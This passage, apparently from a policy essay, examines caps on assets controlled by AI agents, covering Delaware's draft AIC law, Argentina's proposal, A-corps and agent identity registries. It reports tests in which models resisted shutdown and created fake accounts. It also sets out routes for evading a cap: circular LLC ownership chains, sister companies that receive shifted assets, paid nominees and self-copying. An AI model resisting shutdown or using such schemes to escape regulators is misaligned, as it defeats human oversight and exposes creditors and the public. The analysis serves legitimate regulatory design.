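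The withdrawal may not work, because many states dissolve an LLC that goes without a member for a set time, often 90 days, and a court might not accept a company designed to have no owner. Two LLCs could try to get around this by owning each other, like the pair of companies with no outside shareholders in the section on tracing. More simply, a human owner could stay and never interfere.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, looked at several jurisdictions and found that software could run companies under existing law, according to *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025). LoPucki also doubted that one government could prevent this alone, because companies can move their registration to a more permissive place.

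*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that no AI system has yet become a legal person. But if Bayern and LoPucki are right, an agent could run an ordinary LLC without being one, so a cap that covered only special AI companies would be easy to avoid.

### Delaware's draft: who owns the company and who is named

Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, so its company law matters far beyond the state. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage each AIC, which would have exactly one owner, called the member.

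The AIC would be a legal entity separate from its member, with its own property and the ability to sue. The agent would have no share of the profits. This would make part of a regulator's job easier, because everything the agent managed through the AIC would belong to one company with one set of accounts.

AICs would at first exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which companies test a product under supervision while the state suspends some of its rules. A committee with ten voting members, including Delaware's attorney general and chief justice, would have to approve each application. A test could last up to 24 months, and the Act would expire 36 months after it became law unless the legislature extended it. An AIC could test its product only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities. Individuals are not entities, so a shop like Luna's apparently couldn't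 sell to ordinary shoppers as an AIC.

The member could be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. But only entities can apply to the sandbox, so the first owner of any AIC would be an entity, not an individual. The draft does not require a human to own that entity, directly or indirectly.

An AIC's public certificate would give the company's name and purpose, its member's name, the details of its registered office and registered agent (the local firm that receives legal papers), and a statement that an AI agent manages the company. The certificate would not be allowed to include anything else, so it couldn't identify the AI agent, the AI agent's developer or the people behind the member.

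The member has to give the registered agent the name and contact details of one human representative, but this person need not own or decide anything. The application to the committee would include more, such as the criminal records of key staff, but it would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law. A business that dealt with an AIC would learn the member's name and registration number. There would be no federal record of the member's owners either, now that FinCEN has exempted US companies from reporting them.

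The company's operating agreement has to summarise the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", but the agreement isn't a public filing. The member can also change the agent without amending the agreement, as long as the summary stays correct. The draft doesn't forbid one agent from managing ten AICs for ten members, in which case the public record would show ten unconnected companies.

The draft is much better on records. The agent and the member must each document every action they take in a signed record. The member must also keep the records of the test, including everything the agent received and produced, for at least two years after the test and show them to the state on request. In the CSX case, Kaplan had to infer from emails and trading dates that two funds were acting together. An official with the complete logs of two AICs would have far better evidence, but would first need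 a reason to compare them.

### A minimum and no maximum

The draft's capital requirement sets a minimum, not a maximum. Delaware's secretary of state would choose an amount, and an AIC would need at least that much in cash or similar assets. Its total assets would also have to exceed its debts by more than that amount. If the amount were $100,000 and an AIC owed $450,000, it would need more than $550,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or similar assets. An AIC with $5 billion in assets and the same debts and cash would also meet the requirement.

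The draft doesn't limit how much an AIC may own, earn or borrow, or how many companies it may control. It also doesn't limit how many AICs one member may have, although each product needs its own application.

The capital rules encourage members to leave money in the company. An AIC can't pay its member if the payment would take it below the minimum capital, and the member has strong protection from the company's debts and wrongdoing only while the AIC has enough capital. Either the member or the agent may decide to pay out profits, so if neither does, the AIC keeps growing. The rules are sensible protection for people an AIC might harm, who will want it to have money, but they don't limit how much it can accumulate.

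The closest thing to a limit is the company's statement of purpose. An AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking, but it can act only within its stated purpose, and a court can dissolve it for going further. An AIC created to trade timber couldn't start buying television stations, but it could trade any amount of timber. An AIC created to invest in other companies could buy almost anything. The member may rewrite the purpose at any time, but the company can be closed for activity outside the application that the committee approved.

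The two-year deadline may do more to keep AICs small, since it leaves them little time to grow. But the draft requires only the test to end by then. The end of a test isn't among the events that dissolve an AIC, and without one of those events an AIC lasts indefinitely.

### Putting an ordinary company between two AICs

Under Section 81-201 of the draft, an AIC "may not be the member of an AIC". This rules out the simplest chain of AI-run companies, but it covers only direct ownership.

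Suppose AIC One forms an ordinary Delaware LLC, and that LLC applies to form AIC Two. Read literally, the draft allows this, because the LLC is a Delaware entity of a kind that can be a member and it isn't an AIC. AIC One's agent would decide how the LLC acts. Since an AIC's member chooses its manager, the agent could have the LLC appoint a copy of the agent to run AIC Two.

On the same reading, the companies could even lose their human owner:

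1. A person owns LLC A, which is the member of AIC One.
2. AIC One forms LLC B, which becomes the member of AIC Two.
3. The person sells LLC A to AIC Two.

The four companies now own one another in a circle, and each AIC still has an ordinary LLC as its member. Neither certificate has to change after the sale, because the draft's transfer rules cover the member's interest in an AIC, not the ownership of the member. Delaware's ban on a company voting the shares it holds in its majority owner wouldn't obviously help either, since it concerns the stock of corporations.

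A Delaware court might well refuse to read the ban that narrowly. The draft lets general principles of law and equity fill its gaps, and a judge could conclude that the LLC was a way to get around section 81-201.

The committee could deal with the problem sooner by excluding any company that an AIC owns or controls, directly or indirectly, because it can adopt rules and add its own requirements for applicants. It can also attach conditions to an approval, such as requiring permission before the member's ownership changes. If a forbidden chain appeared anyway, the secretary of state could suspend the test and order the AIC's dissolution on the ground that its conduct was contrary to public policy. A court could not review that decision under the state's Administrative Procedures Act.

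These powers are ample, but the committee may not know when it needs them, because the draft doesn't require the application form to ask who owns the applicant. The committee would also cease to exist when the sandbox ended. If Delaware later made AICs permanent and let anyone register one, the gap would remain unless legislators added words such as "directly or indirectly" to the ban, as the sanctions and export rules do.

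The ban may target the wrong ownership chain in any case. An AIC can control more assets without a second AIC by owning any number of ordinary companies outright.

Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the General Assembly. It has cleared a legislative subcommittee, according to Markovic's *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (2026). Because the draft would impose a tax and fees, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass. James Comer, the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

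### Argentina's human promoter

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, set out the idea of "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June (Brakel, *Should AIs be people too?*, 2026). AI agents would run these companies completely (Landymore, *Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI*, 2026). By 10 June the government had sent a proposal to Congress (The News International, *Argentina moves to legalize AI-run ‘non-human corporations’ in world-first proposal*, 2026).

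Argentina's bill is more cautious than the slogan because it requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc reported in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

In company law generally, a promoter is someone who sets up a company, and a legal representative acts on its behalf. Neither is necessarily an owner, so a company could have both without a human shareholder. The requirements give a court someone to pursue, much as a register of beneficial owners does, but they don't limit how much the company can hold.

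Unlimited liability might still keep some companies small. A promoter who could lose a house over the agent's mistakes has a reason to watch the agent and stop it from taking on large debts. Delaware's draft gives the member much less reason to worry, as long as the AIC has enough capital. But a promoter can lose only what they own. If the company owes $50 million and the promoter has $200,000, the creditors get very little, and someone with no savings has almost nothing to lose by signing. The promoter's liability is also for the company's debts, so a profitable company with no debts could grow without putting the promoter at much risk.

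The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that a country which grants AIs legal personhood could become an "AI state", where non-human corporations rule the people. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) accepts this but replies that ordinary corporations already behave like non-human intelligences, pursuing profit whatever the harm. This is a reasonable challenge to capping only AI agents, since company law generally doesn't limit how much a human-run corporation may own. One answer is that a company run only by one agent and its copies lacks the thousands of people an ordinary corporation depends on, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to the police.

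### Connecting an action to a human, and counting the agents

Arbel and colleagues separate two problems that the bills treat as one. Thin identity means connecting an AI system's actions to a human who can answer for them. They compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Thick identity means deciding which AI systems together make up one agent with stable goals of its own.

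Their story about the household assistant and its seventeen copies shows that even the thin kind can be hard. Three months after the assistant speeds up the internet connection, two FBI agents visit the user because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The assistant finds that an AI agent with an unfamiliar version number authorised this. No one claims that agent, and the cheap open-source agents involved no longer exist.

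Delaware's named member and Argentina's promoter both address thin identity. So does a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars anyone who developed or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm on its own.

None of these laws would settle how many agents there are. If one identical twin robs a shop, a court has to know which twin did it, because punishing the other would be unjust and would not deter the robber. Two copies of an AI agent may start out as alike as twins, but they can also share memories, pass tasks back and forth or merge. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will need to penalise AI agents directly, since agents will sometimes do harmful things without telling any human, and a penalty that falls on the wrong agent won't change what the responsible one does.

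A cap needs thick identity for a different reason, because it has to add up everything one agent holds.

### A-corps

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, to solve both problems. AI systems would run the A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and defend itself in court. The law would require identifiable humans to own it.

Each A-corp would have a digital certificate that works like a signature nobody can forge. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager. Anything done with it would count as the A-corp's act, and nothing else would have legal effect on the company. The manager could give other AI agents limited permissions, such as permission to make commitments of up to $10,000 each, and the public registry would record that limit.

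The certificate provides thin identity by linking any valid act to the company and the company to its registered owners. Under Delaware's draft, the links go only as far as the member, which may itself be an LLC.

The argument about thick identity is more ambitious. Arbel and colleagues expect that the way A-corps use their property will determine which AI systems belong together, without an official deciding. An AI agent needs money, energy and, above all, computing power to pursue any goal. If the A-corp owns these, its manager has good reason not to share control with an agent that has different goals and might use them for something else. Companies whose managers choose badly will lose money and eventually fail. The companies that survive should be those whose AI systems work toward the same goals, so the law can treat each company as a single agent and expect it to respond to fines.

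This is a clever answer to the question of liability, but it works less well for a cap. Arbel and colleagues explain why the AI systems inside one A-corp should come to share a goal, but systems that share a goal could still be spread across several A-corps. Two copies of an agent could run separate A-corps and trust each other completely, for the same reason that Arbel and colleagues give for trusting copies within one. A cap on each A-corp would then give them an incentive to split up.

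The permissions don't limit the total either. An agent that can commit $10,000 at a time can commit $10 million in a thousand transactions. The registry could record a running total, but someone would have to require that and decide which companies' totals to combine.

Arbel and colleagues also think too few people would adopt A-corps voluntarily. This seems right, because an agent, or a human who wanted to hide behind one, could choose an LLC and answer fewer questions. A legislature would therefore have to make the A-corp compulsory for anything an AI agent runs.

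### Machine corporations and their sisters

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, take the opposite view of companies like these. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They argue that almost any rights for AI systems would gradually lead to humans losing power, and that "machine corporations" are one of the fastest ways this could happen.

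One reason to limit companies run by AI agents is that companies have many of the rights of people. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel points out that US companies can spend money to influence elections, so an AI agent that ran a company could too. A cap on assets would limit this somewhat, though even a modest fortune can have a large effect on a small election.

Their other main worry is that AI-run companies could copy themselves. In a scenario that Markovic recounts, thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises organisations governed by blockchain software, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files several court challenges at once, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil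 attack, in which one person overwhelms a computer network with fake identities, except that here each identity is a real company that can go to court.

A company can reduce what it stands to lose from breaking the law by moving its money to another company. Suppose it can make $1 million from a fraud, with a 10 percent chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so the fraud is profitable on average. If the company first moves all but $200,000 to a sister company, it can lose only that much, and the expected loss falls to $20,000. Human managers might still hesitate because they could go to prison, a risk an AI agent does not face.

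Creditors can sometimes get a court to reverse a transfer made to keep assets from them. But lawyers have to trace each transfer, and software could make another before the court hears the case. Tracing would take even longer if the transfers went through companies in several countries.

Hoel and Aguirre also expect prosecutors to struggle to prove what a machine corporation intended, since the evidence could be spread over millions or billions of documents of machine reasoning. Delaware's draft would partly address this by presuming that an AI agent knows any fact it possesses or can work out, that it meant to do whatever it did, and that it intended the consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. If similar presumptions applied under a cap, an agent that moved assets just before a count would have to explain itself, though the presumptions wouldn't help against a company formed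 elsewhere.

To prevent this, Hoel and Aguirre would require each company to have an identifiable person who really controls it and answers for its actions. They also want a national registry that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read, and anti-money-laundering standards that could cut machine corporations off from banks. They admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from accepting money to pose as the responsible human, or how far one country can restrict companies formed in another. The first problem is the nominee problem again, which affects the A-corp's human owners just as much.

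The two camps disagree most about how property affects an AI agent. Two of the A-corp's inventors, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, have argued elsewhere that some rights for AI systems could make humans safer. An agent with property in an A-corp has something the law can take away, but Hoel and Aguirre argue that property gives the agent the means to escape control. Both views could be right, depending on how much the agent holds. A fine can deter an agent that has $1 million to lose, so deterrence doesn't require letting it have $1 billion. A cap would preserve much of the deterrence while limiting the danger, provided the agent couldn't hold the rest through sister companies.

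### Whether cost would discourage copying

A defender of A-corps could reply that each company has to register, pay fees and hold some capital, so an agent that sets up needless companies has less money left for its goals. Whether this discourages splitting depends on how large the costs are compared with the cap.

Delaware's draft would tax each AIC $1,000 a year. The table shows how much of this tax a group with $500 million in assets would pay to keep each of its companies within a cap.

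| Cap on each company | Companies needed | Tax per year | Tax as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5 | $5,000 | 0.001% |
| $10 million | 50 | $50,000 | 0.01% |
| $1 million | 500 | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | 5,000 | $5 million | 1% |

Only the lowest cap, $100,000, makes the tax noticeable, and that cap would stop an agent from running most ordinary businesses. The government could raise the tax, but a flat fee high enough to matter to a group with $500 million would ruin a small standalone company.

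A capital requirement deters less than its size suggests, because the company keeps the money. If each of 50 companies had to hold $100,000 in cash, the group would hold $5 million, or 1 percent of its assets, and would lose only some of the return on that money. Running the extra companies needn't cost much either, since a company that only holds property requires few decisions and little computing power.

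The human approvals in Delaware's sandbox would be a much greater obstacle. Fifty AICs testing fifty products would need fifty applications, and a committee that included the chief justice would probably notice. But this check works only for a small experiment, and would end if registration became as routine as it is for LLCs.

Requiring a responsible human, as Hoel and Aguirre propose, could serve some of the same purpose if the law also limited how many companies one person could answer for. Their proposal requires that person to have real control, which nobody can have over hundreds of companies that each make thousands of decisions a day. With a limit of five companies per person, a group of 50 companies would need ten people, any of whom might go to the police.

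## Applying the legal tests to one AI agent

In this invented example, a law bars any one AI agent from controlling more than $100,000. Nadia, who sells kitchen equipment, uses an agent that runs her finances and also does some work for others.

- The agent spends from a $60,000 wallet that belongs to Nadia.
- Nadia owns 60 percent of company A, and the agent votes her shares under a power of attorney. A has assets of $50,000 besides its stake in company B.
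- A owns 50 percent of company B, which has assets of $80,000. Another firm owns the other half.
- One of Nadia's suppliers has hired the agent to manage its purchasing budget of $200,000 a year.
- Two copies of the agent work for other customers, and each directs $90,000.

Neither company has debts. The table shows what the agent controls under each test.

| Test | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
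| Legal title | The agent's name is on nothing | $0 |
| Assets it directs without an intermediate company | The wallet | $60,000 |
| Proportional tracing | $60,000 + 60% of $50,000 + 30% of $80,000 | $114,000 |
| All-or-nothing tracing, with 50% counted as control | $60,000 + $50,000 + $80,000 | $190,000 |
| The same, plus the managed budget | $190,000 + $200,000 | $390,000 |
| The same, plus the copies | $390,000 + 2 × $90,000 | $570,000 |

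The agent is well under the cap on the first two tests and at nearly six times the cap on the last. The tests come from existing law, but none of the 2026 bills and proposals would add up an agent's holdings this way.

### How the count gets from nothing to $570,000

To check legal title, an enforcer needs only the names on the account and in the share registers. Those names all belong to people or companies, so the agent's holdings count as zero under this test, and they would still count as zero if the wallet held $60 million.

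Whoever counts the wallet has to know that the agent can spend from it. The bank may not know this, particularly if its terms treat the agent's requests as Nadia's own. If Nadia has to approve every payment, she and the agent share the power to spend, and the securities rule would count the full $60,000 for each of them.

Proportional tracing normally multiplies ownership stakes. The agent has none, so the calculation treats its 60 percent of A's votes as a 60 percent stake. This attributes to the agent $30,000 of A's own assets and 60 percent of A's 50 percent stake in B, which is 30 percent of B, or $24,000. The enforcer has to find the power of attorney, learn who owns B and value both companies.

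Under all-or-nothing tracing, all of A's $50,000 counts toward the agent's total because the agent holds a majority of A's votes. All of B's $80,000 counts too, because A holds half of B and this version treats 50 percent as control. If the law required more than 50 percent, B's $80,000 wouldn't count and the total would be $110,000. The enforcer should also read both companies' rules. If A needs a two-thirds vote for major decisions, the agent's 60 percent isn't enough to make them. The other owner of B can block anything A proposes, so the agent may have less say over B than the count implies.

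Nadia could exploit this test by selling 11 percent of A for $9,900, the value of that share of A's assets, and putting the money in the wallet. The agent would then have 49 percent of A's votes. Its all-or-nothing count would fall from $190,000 to $69,900, while its proportional count would stay at $114,000. The agent would still run A if the buyers rarely voted.

To add the managed budget to the count, the enforcer needs to see the contract between the supplier and whoever provides the agent's services, which may not appear in Nadia's own accounts. The amount also depends on the date, because an annual budget of $200,000 in January may be almost gone by December. If the supplier released the money monthly, the agent would have about $16,700 at a time, and the count would be about $206,700 instead of $390,000, although the agent would spend just as much over the year.

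Each of the three copies is under the cap by itself, so the last step depends on whether they count as one holder. Arbel and colleagues extend the comparison with identical twins to a pair who are each happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. One twin will confess to the other's crimes, or give her sister everything she owns before a court can seize it. The law has to treat these twins as one person, and treat twins who care only about themselves as two.

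On this view, identical code doesn't settle the matter. Arbel and colleagues imagine one copy told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen, and they find it hard to say whether the two would cooperate or compete. They also cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more often when told that no other copy existed. They take this as a sign that some models care about their copies as they do about themselves. This is weak evidence that copies would pool their money, since a model might resist only because no other copy could finish the task.

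An enforcer would do better to look for things that leave a trace, such as shared memory, transfers between the copies, or instructions from one to another. If Nadia's agent and its copies have none of these and each works only for its own customer, the case for adding the $180,000 is weak.

### Signing keys and spending permissions

A company uses its share register to determine whose votes to count. No equivalent register lists what an agent directs, so an enforcer would have to piece this together from other records.

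A signing key is a secret code that lets software approve a payment or contract in a way that others can verify. In an A-corp, every permission the managing agent gave other agents would lead back to its own key, so an investigator could trace a purchase to the company.

This would improve on a share register by covering everyday spending as well as votes. But a signature proves only which key someone used. Anyone with a copy of the key can produce the same signature, and a person can hold the key while an agent makes every decision.

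Many agents don't have their own key. According to *AI Identity* (2026), only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys, which are passwords that programs use to reach online services, and the rest let agents use credentials meant for humans. If five agents share a key, its records can't show which of them bought something.

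Spending permissions have a different weakness, which is that they describe what an agent may do one action at a time. *Law at the Speed of AI* examines several current systems:

- **NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform** isolates an agent from the rest of a computer and checks each connection it makes against the operator's rules. If the rules allow the agent to contact a supplier, an order above its spending limit looks the same as an order within it.
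- **The Agent Payments Protocol** has the user sign a digital mandate, which the agent shows as proof that the user wants a purchase. Each mandate covers one purchase, and the agent itself isn't registered, so a seller can't tell whether the same agent has been there before.
- **Microsoft Entra Agent ID** requires a human sponsor, or a group of them, for every agent. The records stay inside the organisation that uses the agent, so an outside business can't check them.

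These systems are mainly meant to stop unauthorised actions, so an agent could pass every check while its total grew well past a cap. Permissions can also overstate an agent's role. The supplier may authorise the agent to spend $200,000 but choose nearly every purchase itself.

### Payment records

Bank records have the advantage that neither the agent nor its operator writes them. They would show money leaving Nadia's wallet and the supplier's account, and any transfers between the copies.

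Payment records wouldn't show the agent's votes in A, because voting moves no money. The agent could use those votes to replace A's directors without making a payment. The records also wouldn't show whether Nadia or the agent decided on a payment if both use the same card. Twenty payments in one second would suggest software, but that software could be an ordinary payroll program.

Each bank also sees only its own accounts, so an enforcer would need a common identifier to match the records of several banks.

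### Agent identity schemes

China has gone furthest towards such an identifier. In June 2026 it released seven national standards for connecting AI agents, which cover how agents identify themselves, find one another and use outside tools (Li 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). The framework is meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents (Cao 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*), not to limit what agents hold.

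A separate Chinese system links agents to verified people. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They include the system's architect and staff of the institutions behind it, and they planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026.

1. The police ministry's identity service checks who a person is, including with a face scan. It sends a reference number, but not the person's name, to a second agency, the State Information Center.
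2. The Center links that number to the public half of the agent's signing key and issues a credential.
3. The agent uses the credential to prove to online services that a verified person stands behind it, without revealing who. The services keep a record of each check.
4. To identify the person, a legal authority has to get the reference number from the Center and then the name from the police ministry. Neither agency can do it alone.

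The reference number is the same for all of one person's agents, so the Center can group them into one profile without knowing whose it is. He and colleagues list this as a privacy risk, but enforcing a cap would require almost the same grouping. If banks reported balances under that number, an official could add up everything Nadia's agents directed without learning her name. This would also increase the privacy risk, because the Center would then hold financial information about someone the state could identify with two legal orders.

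The system would still miss a great deal. Linking an agent to a person is voluntary, and services may accept agents that have no credential. An agent's actions outside the system leave no identity record. If the agent creates helpers that use its connection to the system, they share its key, so a signature doesn't show which one acted. The profile also tracks the person rather than the agent, so it wouldn't connect Nadia's agent to the copies that work for other customers.

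Two other designs would fill some of these gaps. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry that lists each helper under the agent that created it, with powers no greater than its creator's. An official could then trace a purchase to the responsible person or company even after the helper had stopped running. But limits on each helper don't cap the total, for the same reason that an A-corp's permissions don't.

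Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose recording two fingerprints for an agent, one of its underlying model and one of its behaviour, along with its key and the human responsible for it. The model fingerprint could show that Nadia's agent and the two copies run on the same model. It would also match every other agent on that model, most of which have nothing to do with her.

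### Unregistered agents and people who take advice

None of these records would reveal an unregistered agent that logs in with a person's password and behaves like a customer. Even a compulsory registry would list only the agents whose operators complied, plus any that investigators found.

A person who acts on an agent's advice is a harder case, because there may be nothing to register. Suppose Nadia takes back the wallet and the power of attorney. Each morning the agent sends her a list of payments and votes, and she enters them herself. The agent now has no key and no permission to spend, and its count for the wallet, A and B is zero under every test in the table, even if she never changes an item on the list.

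As with the trustees in the Esteem case, her perfect record of agreement wouldn't prove that the agent is in control, because she might follow it only when its advice is good. An enforcer could look at how long she takes to decide, or whether she ever asks for a reason. A better test would be to slip a bad recommendation into the list now and then. If she pays three times the market price for saucepans without asking why, her approval does little to limit the agent's control.

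A cap that counted all advice would be too broad, since people also take advice from accountants and satnavs. It could instead count advice only when the person approves nearly everything the agent suggests and fails tests like this one. Checking that would require access to the messages between Nadia and her agent, which is a lot of intrusion for a $60,000 wallet. The intrusion would be easier to justify for an agent that advises the treasurer of a large company.

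### Whether agents would evade a cap more than people do

No country is known to have such a cap, so there is no evasion rate to compare. One argument for expecting less evasion from agents is that an operator can log every message and payment an agent uses to recruit a nominee. But the logs help only if they are stored where neither the agent nor an operator who benefits from the scheme can alter them.

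Agents also need a constant supply of computing power. Arbel and colleagues point out that a stolen copy of a model does nothing until somebody runs it, which usually means paying a computing provider. They would require agents to register and businesses to check the registration. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused. If banks and computing providers refused unregistered agents, a hidden copy would struggle to keep running, let alone build up assets.

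They don't expect businesses to do this without a legal duty. Some customers and sellers prefer anonymity because what they are doing is illegal. Others would rather not know, since checking costs money and drives away business. A platform that earns fees from unregistered agents has little reason to be the first to turn them away.

The computing check may also weaken over time. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. An agent that could run on ordinary computers in homes and offices would be much harder to find than one that depended on a few large providers.

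The main argument for expecting more evasion is that copies are so easy to make. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting another copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company. A copy that shares the original's goals also doesn't charge a fee, the way BCCI's nominees did, or take the shares for itself. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had created fake accounts during a test.

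Arbel and colleagues reply that copying is costly to the original agent, because it can't use any money it gives to a copy. This would discourage an agent that cares about achieving its goal personally, but not one that is content for any copy to succeed.

A new copy of the agent doesn't come with a new bank account, however. To spread $570,000 among holders with no more than $100,000 each, the agent would need at least six separate names on the record. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost. That assumption is sensible for testing a design's security, but it isn't a measurement of what accounts or companies cost. If each name needs a real person who passes an identity check, the amount needed to pay people for the use of their names matters much more than the cost of copying the agent.

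Paid stand-ins may not be hard to find. He et al. expect their system to produce a black market in verified accounts, as other real-name systems have. Because the system checks a person only once, one stand-in could link any number of agents to themselves. A cap would need either a limit on agents per person or a new check for each agent. Even then, an agent could pay six people and have a separate copy of itself deal with each one.

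Penalties are the other difficulty. Fining only Nadia might not change the agent's behaviour, and she may not have known what it was doing. Arbel and colleagues want penalties to fall on the agent's own resources, but in the example it owns nothing that a court could take. Emptying the wallet would punish Nadia too, and seizing the supplier's budget would punish a business that may have done nothing wrong. Cutting off the agent's access is more promising because it doesn't depend on deterrence. Under the Chinese system, the Center can cancel the credentials of all of one person's agents after an official request, and services that require a credential will refuse those agents from their next request. Which agencies may ask for this and how a person could appeal aren't settled, as He and colleagues concede.

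An agent would probably find it harder than a person to evade a cap where banks and computing providers check every agent, and easier elsewhere. The checks would also have to cover people who lend their names to agents, because every scheme for identifying agents ultimately relies on a person, who might lie.

### What a broad count would block

The $390,000 count includes the supplier's whole budget, whatever the agent is allowed to do with it. Suppose the supplier has already chosen its vendors and prices, and the agent only decides which day each order goes out. The agent can't enrich itself or anyone else this way, but the full $200,000 budget would still count toward its total. That is twice the cap, so the agent would have to turn down the job even if it controlled nothing else.

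A payroll agent for a company with 50 employees who each earn $4,000 a month moves $200,000 every month. It doesn't decide who gets the money or how much, and the company would quickly notice if it changed anything. Much ordinary delegated work is similar, so a rule that banned it would prevent a lot of useful work and add almost no safety.

Adding up the money managed by all copies of an agent could do even more damage. If a developer sells the same bookkeeping agent to 10,000 shops and each copy manages $500, the copies together manage $5 million, or 50 times the cap, so no successful product could comply. The developer could get around the rule by making the copies just different enough not to count as copies, which wouldn't make anyone safer.

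A narrower measure would count only what the agent could send to recipients it chooses before a person noticed and stopped it. If the supplier limits the agent to $5,000 a week and checks its spending every Friday, the budget would add $5,000 to the count instead of $200,000. The payroll agent would add nothing if it could pay only the listed employees. Operators would also have a reason to supervise their agents, because checking more often would lower the count.

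The measure has its own weaknesses. The Friday check is useful only if the reviewer reads the transactions, and he or she can approve a page of them unread in a few seconds. An agent that can predict its supervisors well might also send money somewhere that looks normal to them. The measure doesn't cover influence that involves no payment, such as the power to vote out A's directors, so that kind of influence needs a separate rule.

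### A fixed cap, a review or a duty to report

How to count is a separate choice from what should happen to an agent above the line. The table compares three rules for Nadia's agent. Each uses a line of $100,000 and the all-or-nothing count of $190,000.

| Rule | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | The agent has to give up control of at least $90,000 | It applies even if the other owner really runs B |
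| Review | The agent keeps working while an official finds out who runs B | Officials may have more cases than they can handle |
| Duty to report | Nadia files a report and the agent carries on | Nothing stops the agent from growing |

The fixed cap is the only one of the three that software can enforce by itself. A bank could refuse any payment that would take the wallet over $100,000, much as a card network refuses a purchase over a credit limit. This works well for a balance in one account but badly for shares in a private company, because software can't look up what they are worth or whether a 50 percent owner controls the company's decisions. An agent could also go over the cap without doing anything if the prices of its assets rose.

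A review with several levels, like the Federal Reserve's tiers, could deal with such cases. An official might review an agent with a contract to run a company at a lower dollar threshold than one with only a wallet. The official could then require a human to approve A's larger payments and leave the rest alone. But if a million agents passed $100,000 and 1 percent of the cases took an official a full day each, the reviews would take 10,000 working days, or a year's work for about 45 people.

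A duty to report is the least burdensome rule and blocks nothing. It also suits agents better than people in one way, because an agent's operator could send an updated total every day, while a fund may have months to report a shareholding, partly because collecting the figures takes time. The reporting threshold would have to be well below any cap. If it were $100,000, neither customer with a copy holding $90,000 would report anything, and nobody would learn that the copies existed.

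Among the 2026 proposals, Arbel and colleagues come closest to the tiers when they mention licences that would let an A-corp grow as it built up a record of trustworthy behaviour. They also discuss the objection that an AI system might behave well only until it has enough power to misbehave. They answer that other A-corps would benefit from an orderly economy and would help contain one that turned against it. That might happen, but A-corps running on copies of the same model might all turn at the same time.

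*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes something closer to a duty to report, because it would list each agent on an independent registry under a legally responsible person or company. It would also check an agent's acts against its legal instructions in real time and send some decisions to a human. An enforcer could use the registry to learn that Nadia's agent exists and who answers for it. To support a cap, the registry would also need figures for what the agent directs, which banks and companies would have to supply.

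The three rules could also work together if each used a different count. Operators would report using the broadest count, which includes managed budgets and known copies. Control of a company would trigger a review, because a person has to work out who runs B. The fixed cap would apply only to money that the agent could send anywhere. None of these proposals includes this combination or the narrower measure of what an agent could send.

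For Nadia's agent, the reports would total $570,000, split among the people and businesses that it and its copies work for. An official would look at A and B. With the supplier's weekly limit of $5,000, the agent could freely send at most $65,000, which is under the cap, so it could keep working. If the official found that it had been passing money back and forth with its two copies, their $180,000 would also count, and the three together would be $145,000 over the cap.
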